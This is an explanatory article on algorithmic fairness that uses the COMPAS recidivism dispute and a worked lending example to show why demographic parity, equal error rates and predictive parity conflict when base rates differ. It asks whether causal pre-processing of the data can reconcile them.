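# Whether pre-processing can reconcile demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity

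## What do the four fairness criteria measure, and what is pre-processing?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of statistics and computer science that studies whether prediction systems treat groups of people alike. Courts use such systems to estimate which defendants will be arrested again, and lenders use them to estimate which borrowers will fail to repay. The trait that defines the groups, such as race or gender, is called the protected attribute. Most fairness tests compare how often the system predicts the outcome for each group, how often it errs, or how often its predictions prove right. When a system fails a test, one remedy is pre-processing, which means changing the data before training a model on them. A system can pass one test and fail another, and the best-known example is a 2016 dispute over a score called COMPAS.

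### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe's COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) rates a defendant's risk of recidivism, meaning a new offense, on a scale from 1 to 10. The score is based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (May 2016) describes a Wisconsin case in which Judge James Babler had a defendant's COMPAS scores when he rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in state prison. He later cut the sentence to 18 months.

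The reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, had obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and they checked who was arrested again within two years. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low". In the companion piece on method, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their counts give these rates:

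| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated above "low" | 59% | 35% |
| Rated above "low", among those not arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated "low", among those arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Arrested again, among those rated above "low" | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of racial bias mainly on the fourth and fifth rows. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants had been labeled higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants had been rated low-risk more often than Black defendants.

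Northpointe, whose products are now branded equivant, reanalyzed the same data and looked at the last row. Defendants with a higher-risk label were about as likely to be arrested again regardless of group. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects the ProPublica conclusion of racial bias". Outside researchers also rejected that conclusion in a rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, attributing it to faulty statistics.

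Some critics objected that a cut-off of 4 was too low. Raising it does not help much. When ProPublica counted only the "high" scores of 8 to 10, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs, while the figures in the last row of the table stayed roughly equal for every cut-off of 4 or more.

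So each side was right by its own measure. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) observed that the critics and the defenders had tested different conditions. They and Chouldechova proved that such conditions conflict when re-arrest is more common in one group and prediction is imperfect. ProPublica later reported the result in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*.

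Both sides also assumed that a new arrest was the right outcome to check the score against. The county's records contain arrests, which are an imperfect sign of crime. This becomes important when someone proposes changing the outcomes in the data.

### One classifier, two groups

Suppose a lender wants to predict which borrowers will fail to repay. The outcome, Y, is 1 if a borrower fails to repay and 0 if the borrower repays. The lender has a classifier, a rule that outputs a yes-or-no prediction. The prediction, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), is 1 if the rule flags the borrower as unlikely to repay and 0 otherwise. By convention, a prediction of 1 is called "positive", even though it may be unwelcome to the borrower.

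In this example, a lender has 1,000 blue and 1,000 green applicants and gives all of them loans, so it knows how every loan ended. Real lenders do not know whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Of the borrowers, 500 in the blue group and 300 in the green group failed to repay (outcome 1). A group's base rate, or prevalence, is the share of its members with outcome 1, so the base rates are 50% for blue and 30% for green.

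Blue group:

| | Flagged (Ŷ = 1) | Not flagged (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to repay (Y = 1) | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Repaid (Y = 0) | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Green group:

| | Flagged (Ŷ = 1) | Not flagged (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to repay (Y = 1) | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Repaid (Y = 0) | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

The four rates that matter for fairness all come from these counts:

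| Rate | What it divides | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged people by all people | 450/1,000 = 45% | 350/1,000 = 35% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | flagged people who repaid by all who repaid | 100/500 = 20% | 140/700 = 20% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | unflagged people who failed to repay by all who failed to repay | 150/500 = 30% | 90/300 = 30% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | flagged people who failed to repay by all flagged people | 350/450 = 78% | 210/350 = 60% |

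Each criterion requires one of these rates to be equal for both groups. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, which the lender's classifier does not have. Its FPRs are equal, and so are its FNRs. Researchers often group these two criteria as error rate balance, or equalized odds, which the classifier satisfies. Predictive parity requires equal PPVs, but the classifier's PPVs differ by 18 percentage points. Overall accuracy is similar (75% for blue, 77% for green), so a lender who looked only at accuracy would not notice the differences in selection rate and PPV.

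An FPR is calculated among people with the same actual outcome, and a PPV among people with the same predicted outcome. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) call errors measured the first way "conditional procedure error" and errors measured the second way "conditional use error", since a person who uses a prediction does not yet know the outcome. They also show that the second can change while the first stays the same. They start from an invented table of women on parole, half of whom fail, and double only the number who fail to get a table for men. The FPR and FNR stay at 40%, but the share of failure predictions that are wrong drops from 40% to 25%.

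A blue borrower and a green borrower who will both repay have the same 20% risk of being wrongly flagged, so by that standard they are treated equally. But if the lender refuses everyone it flags, 40 of every 100 refused green borrowers would have repaid, compared with 22 of every 100 refused blue borrowers. Green borrowers can fairly complain that the lender refuses them on weaker evidence, while blue borrowers can complain that it refuses more of them.

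Demographic parity does not depend on outcomes, and its appeal varies with the setting. Chouldechova finds it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting recidivism, and does not consider it further. Lending is somewhere in between. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace these arguments to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and found that they could not all be satisfied at once.

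### The criteria in symbols

The proofs and causal arguments need more compact notation. A stands for the protected attribute, here blue or green. The vertical bar means "given" or "among those for whom", so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = blue) is the probability of a flag among blue borrowers. The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of". Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other.

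Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, whose argument is the main subject here, write the criteria as follows:

- Demographic parity is Ŷ ⫫ A, also known as independence. Knowing a borrower's group tells you nothing about whether the borrower has a flag.
- Error rate balance is Ŷ ⫫ A | Y, also known as separation. Among people with the same outcome, group tells you nothing about the flag.
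- Predictive parity is Y ⫫ A | Ŷ, also known as sufficiency. Among people with the same prediction, group tells you nothing about the outcome.

A bar in an independence statement means that you first sort people by the variable after the bar, then check for independence within each set. Separation sorts people by whether they repaid. Among those who failed to repay, 350 of 500 blue members and 210 of 300 green members are flagged, which is 70% of each group. Among those who repaid, 20% of each group are flagged, so separation holds. Sufficiency sorts people by whether they are flagged. Among flagged people, 78% of blue members and 60% of green members failed to repay, so repayment still depends on group and sufficiency fails.

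Sufficiency is stricter than predictive parity as usually defined. Both require equal shares of correct predictions across groups among the flagged, but sufficiency also requires them among the unflagged. In the lender's tables, the shares among the unflagged are 73% for blue (400 of 550) and 86% for green (560 of 650), so the classifier fails both criteria. COMPAS comes closer to meeting predictive parity than sufficiency. Among defendants rated "low", 65% of Black and 71% of white defendants were not arrested again, a wider gap than among those rated above "low". Leininger and colleagues define predictive parity in the stricter sense but report only the PPV in their experiments. Below, "predictive parity" means equal PPVs unless the text says otherwise.

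### Scores and yes-or-no predictions

Many systems produce a score before anyone makes a yes-or-no decision, and the usual counterpart of predictive parity for scores is calibration. A score has calibration within groups if, in each group, a share s of the people who receive score s have outcome 1. If 100 blue borrowers have a score of 80%, about 80 of them should fail to repay, and the same should be true of green borrowers with that score. Chouldechova uses a weaker version, which requires only that the share at each score be the same in both groups. That version suits COMPAS, since a score of 8 out of 10 is not a probability.

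Kleinberg and colleagues give a practical reason to want calibration. If the same score meant different risks in the two groups, a decision-maker would have a clear incentive to treat people with equal scores differently based on their group.

It is tempting to think that a calibrated score, cut at some threshold, must give predictive parity. It need not, as the lender's own classifier can show. Suppose its flags come from this score, with a flag for everyone above 50%:

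| Score | Blue borrowers | of whom failed to repay | Green borrowers | of whom failed to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 170 | 17 | 550 | 55 |
| 35% | 380 | 133 | 100 | 35 |
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 280 | 154 |
| 80% | 410 | 328 | 70 | 56 |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, because in each row the share who failed equals the score. A cutoff of 50% gives the two tables above, with 450 blue and 350 green borrowers flagged and PPVs of 78% and 60%. The PPVs differ because each is an average over everyone above the cutoff, and most flagged blue borrowers have a score of 80%, while most flagged green borrowers have a score of 55%. A lender who sees only the flag can't see this difference in scores.

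Equal error rates also have a counterpart for scores, which Kleinberg and colleagues call balance. Balance for the positive class holds if people with outcome 1 have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class is the same condition for outcome 0. In the example, borrowers who failed to repay have an average score of about 65% in the blue group and 49% in the green group, so balance fails even though both groups have the same FPR and the same FNR at the 50% cut-off. Theorems about scores therefore concern different conditions from theorems about flags.

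### Where to intervene

If the lender finds the gaps unacceptable, it can try to reduce them. Reviews such as *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) classify the remedies by when they are applied.

Post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs without changing the model. To reach demographic parity, the lender could lower the blue selection rate to 35% by removing 100 flags. It would remove the flags of the 40 blue borrowers who scored 55% and of 60 picked at random from the 410 who scored 80%. That leaves 350 blue flags, of which 280 are correct. The selection rates now match, but the blue FPR has dropped to 14% and the blue FNR has risen to 44%, so the classifier no longer has error rate balance. The gap in PPV has also grown slightly (80% against 60%). Post-processing methods do not need access to the training procedure, but they usually have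 to treat people differently by group at the moment of decision.

In-processing changes the training itself. Training normally searches for the model with the smallest prediction error. An in-processing method adds a penalty for unfairness to the quantity minimized during training. Leininger and colleagues, for instance, use the gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities, multiplied by a weight λ. The larger λ is, the more accuracy can be lost to close the gap. Such methods can be computationally demanding and tied to one kind of model, according to *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*.

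Pre-processing changes the data before training, and the lender can then train any model in the ordinary way. Pre-processing can alter three things in a dataset.

The features are the recorded facts from which the model predicts, such as debt or income. The crudest change is to delete the protected attribute, though the remaining features may still reveal it. *IFFair* (2025) describes other methods that adjust a feature until its distribution is the same in both groups. The weights set how much each person counts in training, and a lender can raise the weight of some kinds of borrower without changing any recorded facts. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) uses this approach. A method can also relabel some people's outcomes, so that a borrower recorded as failing to repay counts as having repaid.

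Every criterion except demographic parity compares predictions with outcomes, so a method that changes the outcomes, unlike one that changes only the features, also changes what the predictions are judged against. If a method turns 200 of the blue group's 500 failures into repayments, the blue base rate becomes 30%, the same as the green one. The FPR, FNR and PPV then depend on whether one computes them from the recorded or the transformed outcomes. Most definitions of pre-processing cover only the training data, so the test data keep their recorded outcomes. Leininger and colleagues transform the test data as well.

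### Causal graphs

Their method relies on a causal model to decide which outcomes to change and by how much. We cannot derive that model from the data here. The tables above show that blue borrowers fail to repay more often, but the counts would be the same whether the reason were higher debt, larger loans, or worse treatment by the lender after the loan began.

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop, which is why the literature speaks of directed acyclic graphs, or DAGs. Leininger and colleagues use a loan example with five variables: the applicant's group, age, credit amount, debt, and failure to repay. The equations of their simulation correspond to these arrows:

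| Variable | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|
| Group (A) | none |
| Age | none |
| Credit amount | group, age |
| Debt | group, age |
| Failure to repay (Y) | group, age, credit amount, debt |

We can read the graph as a procedure for generating a borrower. It draws the group and age at random, then the credit amount and debt from distributions that depend on group and age, and finally the outcome from a probability that depends on all four. A missing arrow is also an assumption. The graph has no arrow between debt and credit amount because it assumes that neither directly influences the other.

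The group affects failure to repay along several paths. The arrow straight from group to failure to repay is a direct effect, and the paths through debt and credit amount are indirect effects. The group's descendants are the variables reached by following arrows forward from it, which here are credit amount, debt and failure to repay. Switching a borrower's group in the recipe might change any of these, but it would not change age, which is not a descendant. Age is a confounder in this graph, a common cause of several other variables. If older applicants carry less debt and repay more reliably, debt and failure to repay will be correlated partly because of age, and an analyst who ignored age would overstate the effect of debt.

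In this model, no arrow leads into the group, so any statistical link between group and outcome must run forward along those paths, and cutting them removes the link. The analyst has to choose the arrows because the data alone rarely determine them, and a different graph would lead to a different transformation of the same borrowers' data.

Leininger and colleagues use such a graph to approximate a "fictitious and normatively desired" (FiND) world, in which the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome. They report that all four criteria hold there at once, at least approximately. Can such pre-processing reconcile demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity for two groups whose recorded base rates differ? If the criteria hold on the transformed outcomes but not on the recorded ones, what has been reconciled?

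## Why can the criteria not all hold when base rates differ?

The lender's classifier has equal error rates but unequal PPVs. Better tuning will not remove the difference as long as 50% of blue borrowers and 30% of green borrowers fail to repay. A group's base rate, PPV, FPR and FNR all come from the same four counts, so three of them normally determine the fourth. Chouldechova expressed this dependence as an equation for flags, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved a corresponding theorem for scores.

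### One equation for four rates

In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have outcome 1. The classifier misses a share FNR of them and flags the rest, which gives pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. The remaining (1 − p)N people have outcome 0, and the classifier flags a share FPR of them, which gives (1 − p)N × FPR false flags.

For any given PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for each correct one. (If PPV is 75%, there is one false flag for every three correct flags.) Dividing the number of false flags by the number of correct flags must give the same ratio:

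(1 − PPV)/PPV = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)]

Solving for FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds of outcome 1, which are 1 for the blue group and 3/7 for the green group. If both groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the other two factors are the same for both, so the FPRs must differ in the same proportion as the odds.

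Suppose the lender wants to raise the green group's PPV to the blue group's 78% while keeping the green FNR at 30%. The blue group has 100 false flags for 350 correct ones, a ratio of 2/7, so the green FPR must be 3/7 × 2/7 × 7/10, or 8.6%. The lender still flags 210 green borrowers who fail to repay, but it can wrongly flag only 60 of the 700 who repay, down from 140. The PPVs now match, but a borrower who will repay has a 20% risk of a false flag in the blue group and an 8.6% risk in the green group.

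The lender could try to equalize the FPRs as well. It cannot do this at 20%, because 140 false flags in the green group would need 490 correct flags to keep the PPV at 78%, and only 300 green borrowers failed to repay. It can do it at 8.6% by flagging fewer blue borrowers, but then it catches only 150 of the 500 blue borrowers who fail. Chouldechova lists the three ways to give something up, and in the lender's case they look like this:

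| What the lender gives up | PPV (blue / green) | FPR (blue / green) | FNR (blue / green) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal PPVs (the original classifier) | 78% / 60% | 20% / 20% | 30% / 30% |
| Equal FPRs | 78% / 78% | 20% / 8.6% | 30% / 30% |
| Equal FNRs | 78% / 78% | 8.6% / 8.6% | 70% / 30% |

Equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold despite different base rates if every flag is correct. PPV is then 100% and FPR is 0 in both groups, and the identity holds for any base rates and any shared FNR. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, when base rates differ, equal error rates and equal PPVs are possible only if the classifier makes no false flags or no correct ones. Sufficiency, the stricter version of predictive parity, also requires unflagged people to fail to repay at the same rate in both groups. If the lender made no false flags but missed 30% of failures in each group, 23% of unflagged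 blue borrowers would fail to repay, compared with 11% of unflagged green borrowers. Those shares become equal only when the FNR is also 0, which means perfect prediction.

### What the identity implies for COMPAS

The Broward County base rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, correspond to odds of about 1.04 and 0.64. If the two groups had equal PPVs and FNRs, the FPR for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the FPR for white defendants. The gap ProPublica reported was somewhat larger because the FNR for Black defendants was also lower.

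Chouldechova calculated how closing the FPR gap while keeping predictive parity would affect the FNR for Black defendants. Holding their PPV at 59.1%, the figure for white defendants, and lowering their FPR to the white rate would raise their FNR from 28% in the actual data to around 70%. This means that around 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested again would have been rated "low".

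The alternative is to equalize the error rates and let the PPVs differ. If Black defendants had the same FPR and FNR as white defendants, the identity implies that their PPV would be about 70%, compared with 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best option in at least some cases, and notes that it can be achieved with separate cut-offs for the two groups. Keeping the PPVs equal and adjusting one error rate tends to help one set of defendants, such as those who will not reoffend, while harming another.

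Chouldechova also shows how unequal error rates lead to unequal sentences. If a rule gives the minimum sentence to everyone rated "low" and the maximum to everyone else, then among people who will not be arrested again, the groups' average sentences differ by the sentencing range multiplied by the gap in FPR. With a range of 12 months, the COMPAS gap of 21 percentage points adds about two and a half months to the average sentence of Black defendants who will not be arrested again.

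Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the odds of a rating above "low" were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offenses and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

### Two lines that meet at one point

Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conflict arises even for scores that have not been cut at a threshold, although a score contains more information than a flag. A score can satisfy calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class together only if it predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

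The proof starts with calibration. In the lender's score table, 410 blue borrowers have a score of 80%, and 328 of them fail to repay. Their scores also add up to 328 (410 × 0.8). The same is true in every row of a calibrated table, so the sum of all scores in a group equals the number of people in the group with outcome 1, which is 500 for blue and 300 for green.

Now divide that sum by outcome. Let x be the average score of the people in a group with outcome 0, and y the average score of those with outcome 1. In a group of N people with base rate p, the sum is (1 − p)N × x + pN × y, and calibration makes it equal to pN. Dividing by N gives

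(1 − p)x + py = p

This is the equation of a straight line in x and y that depends only on the base rate. For the blue group it is 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, and for the green group it is 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. Any calibrated score puts each group somewhere on its own line. The lender's score puts the blue group at x = 35%, y = 65% and the green group at x = 22%, y = 49%.

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so both groups must be at a point that lies on both lines. Every such line passes through x = 0, y = 1, and lines for different base rates have different slopes, so they meet only there. At that point, people with outcome 0 have an average score of 0. Since scores cannot be negative, each of them must score exactly 0. By the same reasoning, everyone with outcome 1 scores 1, so prediction is perfect. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and the proof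 rules nothing out.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, plot the same lines with x as a generalized FPR on one axis and 1 − y as a generalized FNR on the other. Perfect prediction is at the origin, and each group's line runs from there to the least informative calibrated score, which assigns everyone the group's base rate. At this endpoint, the blue group has an FPR and an FNR of 50%, while the green group has an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 70%. Improving a calibrated score moves a group toward the origin, which lowers both errors.

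The drawing also shows a possible compromise, which is to keep calibration and equalize only one of the two error rates. Pleiss and colleagues assume that nobody can improve the score for the group with the larger error, so the other group's score has to get worse. They show that the best method is to give randomly chosen members of the better-predicted group the group's base rate instead of their own score. They consider this unsatisfactory, especially in health care or criminal justice.

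Sometimes even that is impossible. The lender's generalized FNR is 35% for blue borrowers and 51% for green borrowers. If the lender withheld all information about blue borrowers and gave each a score of 50%, their FNR would rise only to 50%. Equalizing the generalized FPRs is also impossible, because the green FPR can rise to at most 30% and the blue FPR is already 35%.

### If the conditions hold only approximately

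Exact equality is a lot to ask of real data, so Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Suppose that calibration and both balance conditions hold to within a relative error of ε. Then one of two things must be true. Either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with outcome 1 have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in each group, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

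With a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105. The lender's base rates differ by 20 points, so its score would have to average almost 90% among borrowers who fail to repay, compared with 65% and 49% now. With a tolerance of 5%, f(ε) is about 0.32, which is larger than the lender's gap in base rates, so the approximate theorem has no consequence for the lender.

Matsui Smola and Smola give a bound that is more useful at such tolerances. If a calibrated score's averages differ between the groups by at most d within each outcome, then the average distance between score and outcome in either group is at most d divided by the gap in base rates. If the lender allows a difference of 5 points, the average distance can be at most 25 points. The current distances are 35 points for blue borrowers and 31 for green ones, so the lender would need a substantially better score.

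The conflict is therefore mild when base rates are close or predictions are good. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) examined which classifiers remain possible as groups are allowed to differ more on the criteria. If no difference is allowed, such classifiers exist only where base rates are equal. If differences of up to 5 percentage points are allowed, many exist when base rates differ by less than 20 points.

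### Adding demographic parity

Demographic parity conflicts with both of the other criteria, even though it ignores outcomes. Matsui Smola and Smola use a single decomposition to cover all three pairs of criteria. They state it for full score distributions, but averages are enough to show how it works.

Call the groups a and b. A group's average score is p × y + (1 − p) × x, the averages for the two outcomes weighted by how common each outcome is. Subtracting group b's average from group a's and rearranging gives

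gap in average score = p_a × (gap among people with outcome 1) + (1 − p_a) × (gap among people with outcome 0) + (p_a − p_b) × signal

The signal in group b is the average score of people with outcome 1 minus the average score of people with outcome 0. A score with no predictive value has a signal of 0, and a perfect score has a signal of 1.

In the lender's case, with blue as group a, the gap in average score is 20 points. The signal in the green group is 0.27, so the last term accounts for only 5.4 of those points (20 × 0.27). The other 14.6 come from the gaps within each outcome, which violate balance.

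Each criterion fixes part of the equation:

- Demographic parity makes the left side zero.
- Error rate balance makes both gaps within outcomes zero.
- Calibration makes the left side equal to p_a − p_b, because each group's average score must equal its base rate.

The conflicts follow when p_a and p_b differ.

When base rates differ, no score can satisfy both calibration and demographic parity, because the difference between the groups' average scores would have to equal both zero and the difference in their base rates, p_a − p_b. For example, if the base rates are 50% for blue borrowers and 30% for green ones, a calibrated score must have those same averages, which violates demographic parity.

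Demographic parity and error rate balance together require (p_a − p_b) × signal = 0, where p_a and p_b are the two groups' base rates and the signal is the difference in average score between people who will repay and people who will not. Because the base rates differ, the signal must be zero, which means both kinds of people have the same average score. When the criteria apply to the whole distribution of scores, the score is statistically independent of the outcome and carries no information about it.

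Let p_a and p_b be the base rates of the two groups, and let the signal be the average score of people with positive outcomes minus the average score of people with negative outcomes, with scores between 0 and 1. Calibration and error rate balance together imply that p_a − p_b = (p_a − p_b) × signal. If the base rates differ, the signal must be 1, which means that prediction is perfect. This is the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

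A flag is a score that can only be 0 or 1, so the decomposition also applies to the lender's selection rates. The classifier flags 70% of the people who fail to repay and 20% of those who repay, so its signal is 0.5. With equal error rates, the gap in selection rates is the 20-point gap in base rates times 0.5, or 10 points (45% versus 35%). The lender could shrink this gap while keeping error rates equal only by making its flags less informative.

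Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give an invented mortgage example of a classifier that satisfies both demographic parity and error rate balance. A bank preselects applicants it expects to repay. Of 6,000 applicants with long work experience, 2,000 repaid on time, and of 2,000 young applicants, only 200 did. The classifier selects 30% of each category: 600 of the 2,000 experienced applicants who repaid, 1,200 of the 4,000 who did not, 60 of the 200 young applicants who repaid and 540 of the 1,800 who did not. Among those selected, 33% of the experienced and 10% of the young repay, the same as before selection, so the bank could have done as well by selecting applicants at random.

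Legal and professional frameworks often rely on demographic parity, partly because it can be checked without knowing the true outcomes. Bargh and colleagues recommend first checking whether the base rates differ, because if they do, enforcing demographic parity will make the error rates unequal for any classifier that is better than chance.

Demographic parity conflicts less with predictive parity than with calibration, because predictive parity concerns only flagged people. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that selection rates and PPVs can both be equal when base rates differ. Suppose the lender flags 350 borrowers in each group, and 210 of each group's flags are correct. The selection rates are both 35%, and the PPVs are both 60%. But the lender catches 70% of the green borrowers who fail to repay and only 42% of the blue ones. Among unflagged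 borrowers, 45% of the blue group and 14% of the green group fail. The further apart the base rates are, the smaller the share of failures the lender can catch in the group with the higher base rate.

*Maximal Fairness* (2023) extended this kind of analysis to seven group measures for yes-or-no predictions, including demographic parity, predictive parity and equal overall accuracy. It found twelve combinations to which no further measure can be added. Five contain three measures and seven contain two.

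In educational testing research, Richard Darlington proved in 1971 that two definitions of a fair test conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group membership (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018, *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*). Kleinberg and colleagues' later result has the same two exceptions.

### What the theorems assume about the data

The proofs use only counting and averaging, applied to two groups in which each person has an outcome of 0 or 1 and a flag or score. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that they assume nothing about the process that produced the outcomes, the features or the group memberships. The method of scoring doesn't matter either, so a neural network, a questionnaire and a judge working from experience all face the same limits.

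This also means that the conflict is not evidence of discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Unless a test for carriers is perfect, at least one of three things must happen: its estimates are too high or too low for at least one sex, healthy people of one sex receive higher risk estimates on average than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex receive higher estimates on average than carriers of the other. They describe this as a fact about risk estimates, not about medicine. The same arithmetic applies if the base rates differ because of past injustice.

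The result depends on the outcome having only two values. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a counterexample for numerical outcomes, such as the amount a borrower leaves unpaid. In it, an imperfect predictor is calibrated within groups and balanced across them even though the groups' average outcomes differ. The defaults and re-arrests discussed here are yes-or-no outcomes, so this exception does not apply to them.

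The theorems apply to a set of people together with a set of outcomes. Suppose the lender adjusts the features, reweights the borrowers or relabels some of the training data, and then trains a new model. The new model may flag different people, and its error rates may be closer or further apart. But if the lender judges it on the same 2,000 borrowers and their recorded outcomes, the blue group still has 500 failures and the green group still has 300. The identity applies with the same two values of p, so the lender must still choose between equal PPVs and equal error rates. Pre-processing can influence which criterion fails and by how much, but it cannot achieve both equal PPVs and equal error rates on those outcomes unless the model predicts perfectly.

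The conflict can be avoided only if the outcomes used to judge the classifier change, for instance because people behave differently. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who respond to the classifier, such as by complying with a rule when it changes their incentives. In that model, a designer can achieve both error rate balance and predictive parity, even if the groups face very different costs. Chouldechova's identity still holds for the resulting behavior, so a rule that meets both criteria and makes some false and some correct flags must have equalized the groups' base rates in the recorded outcomes. Relabeling a dataset also equalizes the base rates, but it doesn't change which borrowers repaid.

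## When can all the criteria hold at once?

All four criteria can hold together only if the groups have the same base rate. If the base rates differ, any classifier that satisfies demographic parity and error rate balance is no better than chance. Its PPV in each group equals that group's base rate, so predictive parity fails. A perfect classifier would violate demographic parity, because it would flag 50% of the blue group and 30% of the green group.

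### Equal base rates are not enough

Suppose one fair coin decides whether a person is blue or green, and another decides whether their outcome is 0 or 1. Half of each group then has outcome 1, so the base rates are equal. Suppose also that the prediction equals the outcome for blue people and the opposite of the outcome for green people.

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
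| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| FPR | 0% | 100% |
| FNR | 0% | 100% |
| PPV | 100% | 0% |

Demographic parity holds, but equal error rates and predictive parity fail as badly as they can. The outcome and the prediction are each independent of the group, but not jointly. Anyone with a prediction of 1 and an outcome of 0 must be in the green group.

Poorer data on one group is enough to produce a milder version of this classifier unintentionally. Suppose 400 of 1,000 borrowers in each group fail to repay, and the lender flags 400 in each. It has long credit histories for blue borrowers and short ones for green borrowers, so 300 of the blue flags are correct and only 200 of the green ones. The base rates and selection rates match, but the FPR is 17% for blue and 33% for green, the FNR is 25% and 50%, and the PPV is 75% and 50%.

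### What else has to match

If we write a group's table as shares of the group, it has four cells that add up to 100%, so three numbers determine it. The base rate p, the FPR and the FNR are three such numbers, and the other two rates follow from them:

selection rate = p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR

PPV = p × (1 − FNR) / selection rate

If the base rate, FPR and FNR are each equal across groups, the selection rates and PPVs must be equal too. The lender's original classifier has an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 30% in both groups. If 30% of blue borrowers failed to repay instead of 50%, it would flag 350 of them, 210 correctly, as it does in the green group.

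If the groups have equal base rates and each has some correct and some false flags, then matching any two of the four rates (selection rate, FPR, FNR and PPV) across groups makes the other two match as well. In the coin example only the selection rate matches, and one matching rate is not enough.

Defrance and De Bie (2023) note in *Maximal Fairness* that when base rates are equal, the two tables can be identical, which satisfies any measure computed from them. They still don't call the criteria compatible, because base rates are a property of the data that a classifier's designer cannot control. Anyone who changes the outcomes, in the data or in reality, drops the assumption that base rates are outside the designer's control.

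The two tables are identical exactly when the prediction and the outcome are *jointly* independent of the group, written (Ŷ, Y) ⫫ A. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* that this condition is equivalent to equal base rates, demographic parity, separation and sufficiency all holding at once.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that if a flag or score never determines a person's outcome or group with certainty, separation and sufficiency can hold together only when the groups have equal base rates. Because separation also requires equal error rates, the groups then have identical tables of outcomes and predictions.

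### A condition that covers every classifier

Joint independence of prediction and outcome is a fact about one classifier. If the lender trains a new model next year, it has to check again. A stronger condition settles the matter for all models at once. Let X stand for a borrower's features, such as debt and income. The condition is

(X, Y) ⫫ A

which means that every combination of features and outcome is equally common in both groups. Take any rule that uses only the features. The share of blue borrowers whom it flags and who fail to repay is the sum, over all the feature combinations that the rule flags, of the share of blue borrowers who have that combination and fail. Each of those shares is the same in the green group, so the sums are the same. The same reasoning applies to the other three cells, and to any model and any cut-off.

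The decision rule must not use group membership. If a lender set separate cut-offs for blue and green borrowers, it would create gaps that were not in the data. In a finite sample, the rates will match only approximately.

Making the features and the outcome each independent of the group is not enough for all the criteria to hold. In the coin example, suppose the second coin decides a feature that the lender can see. Borrowers with heads fail to repay in the blue group, and borrowers with tails fail to repay in the green group. The feature has the same distribution in both groups, and the base rates are equal. But a lender that flags everyone with heads gets the error rates in the table above, with an FPR of 0% for the blue group and 100% for the green group. A pre-processing method could therefore equalize every feature and the base rates and still leave very unequal errors, because the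 features relate to the outcome differently in each group. The FiND world, in which the group has no causal effect on the outcome, is supposed to satisfy the joint condition.

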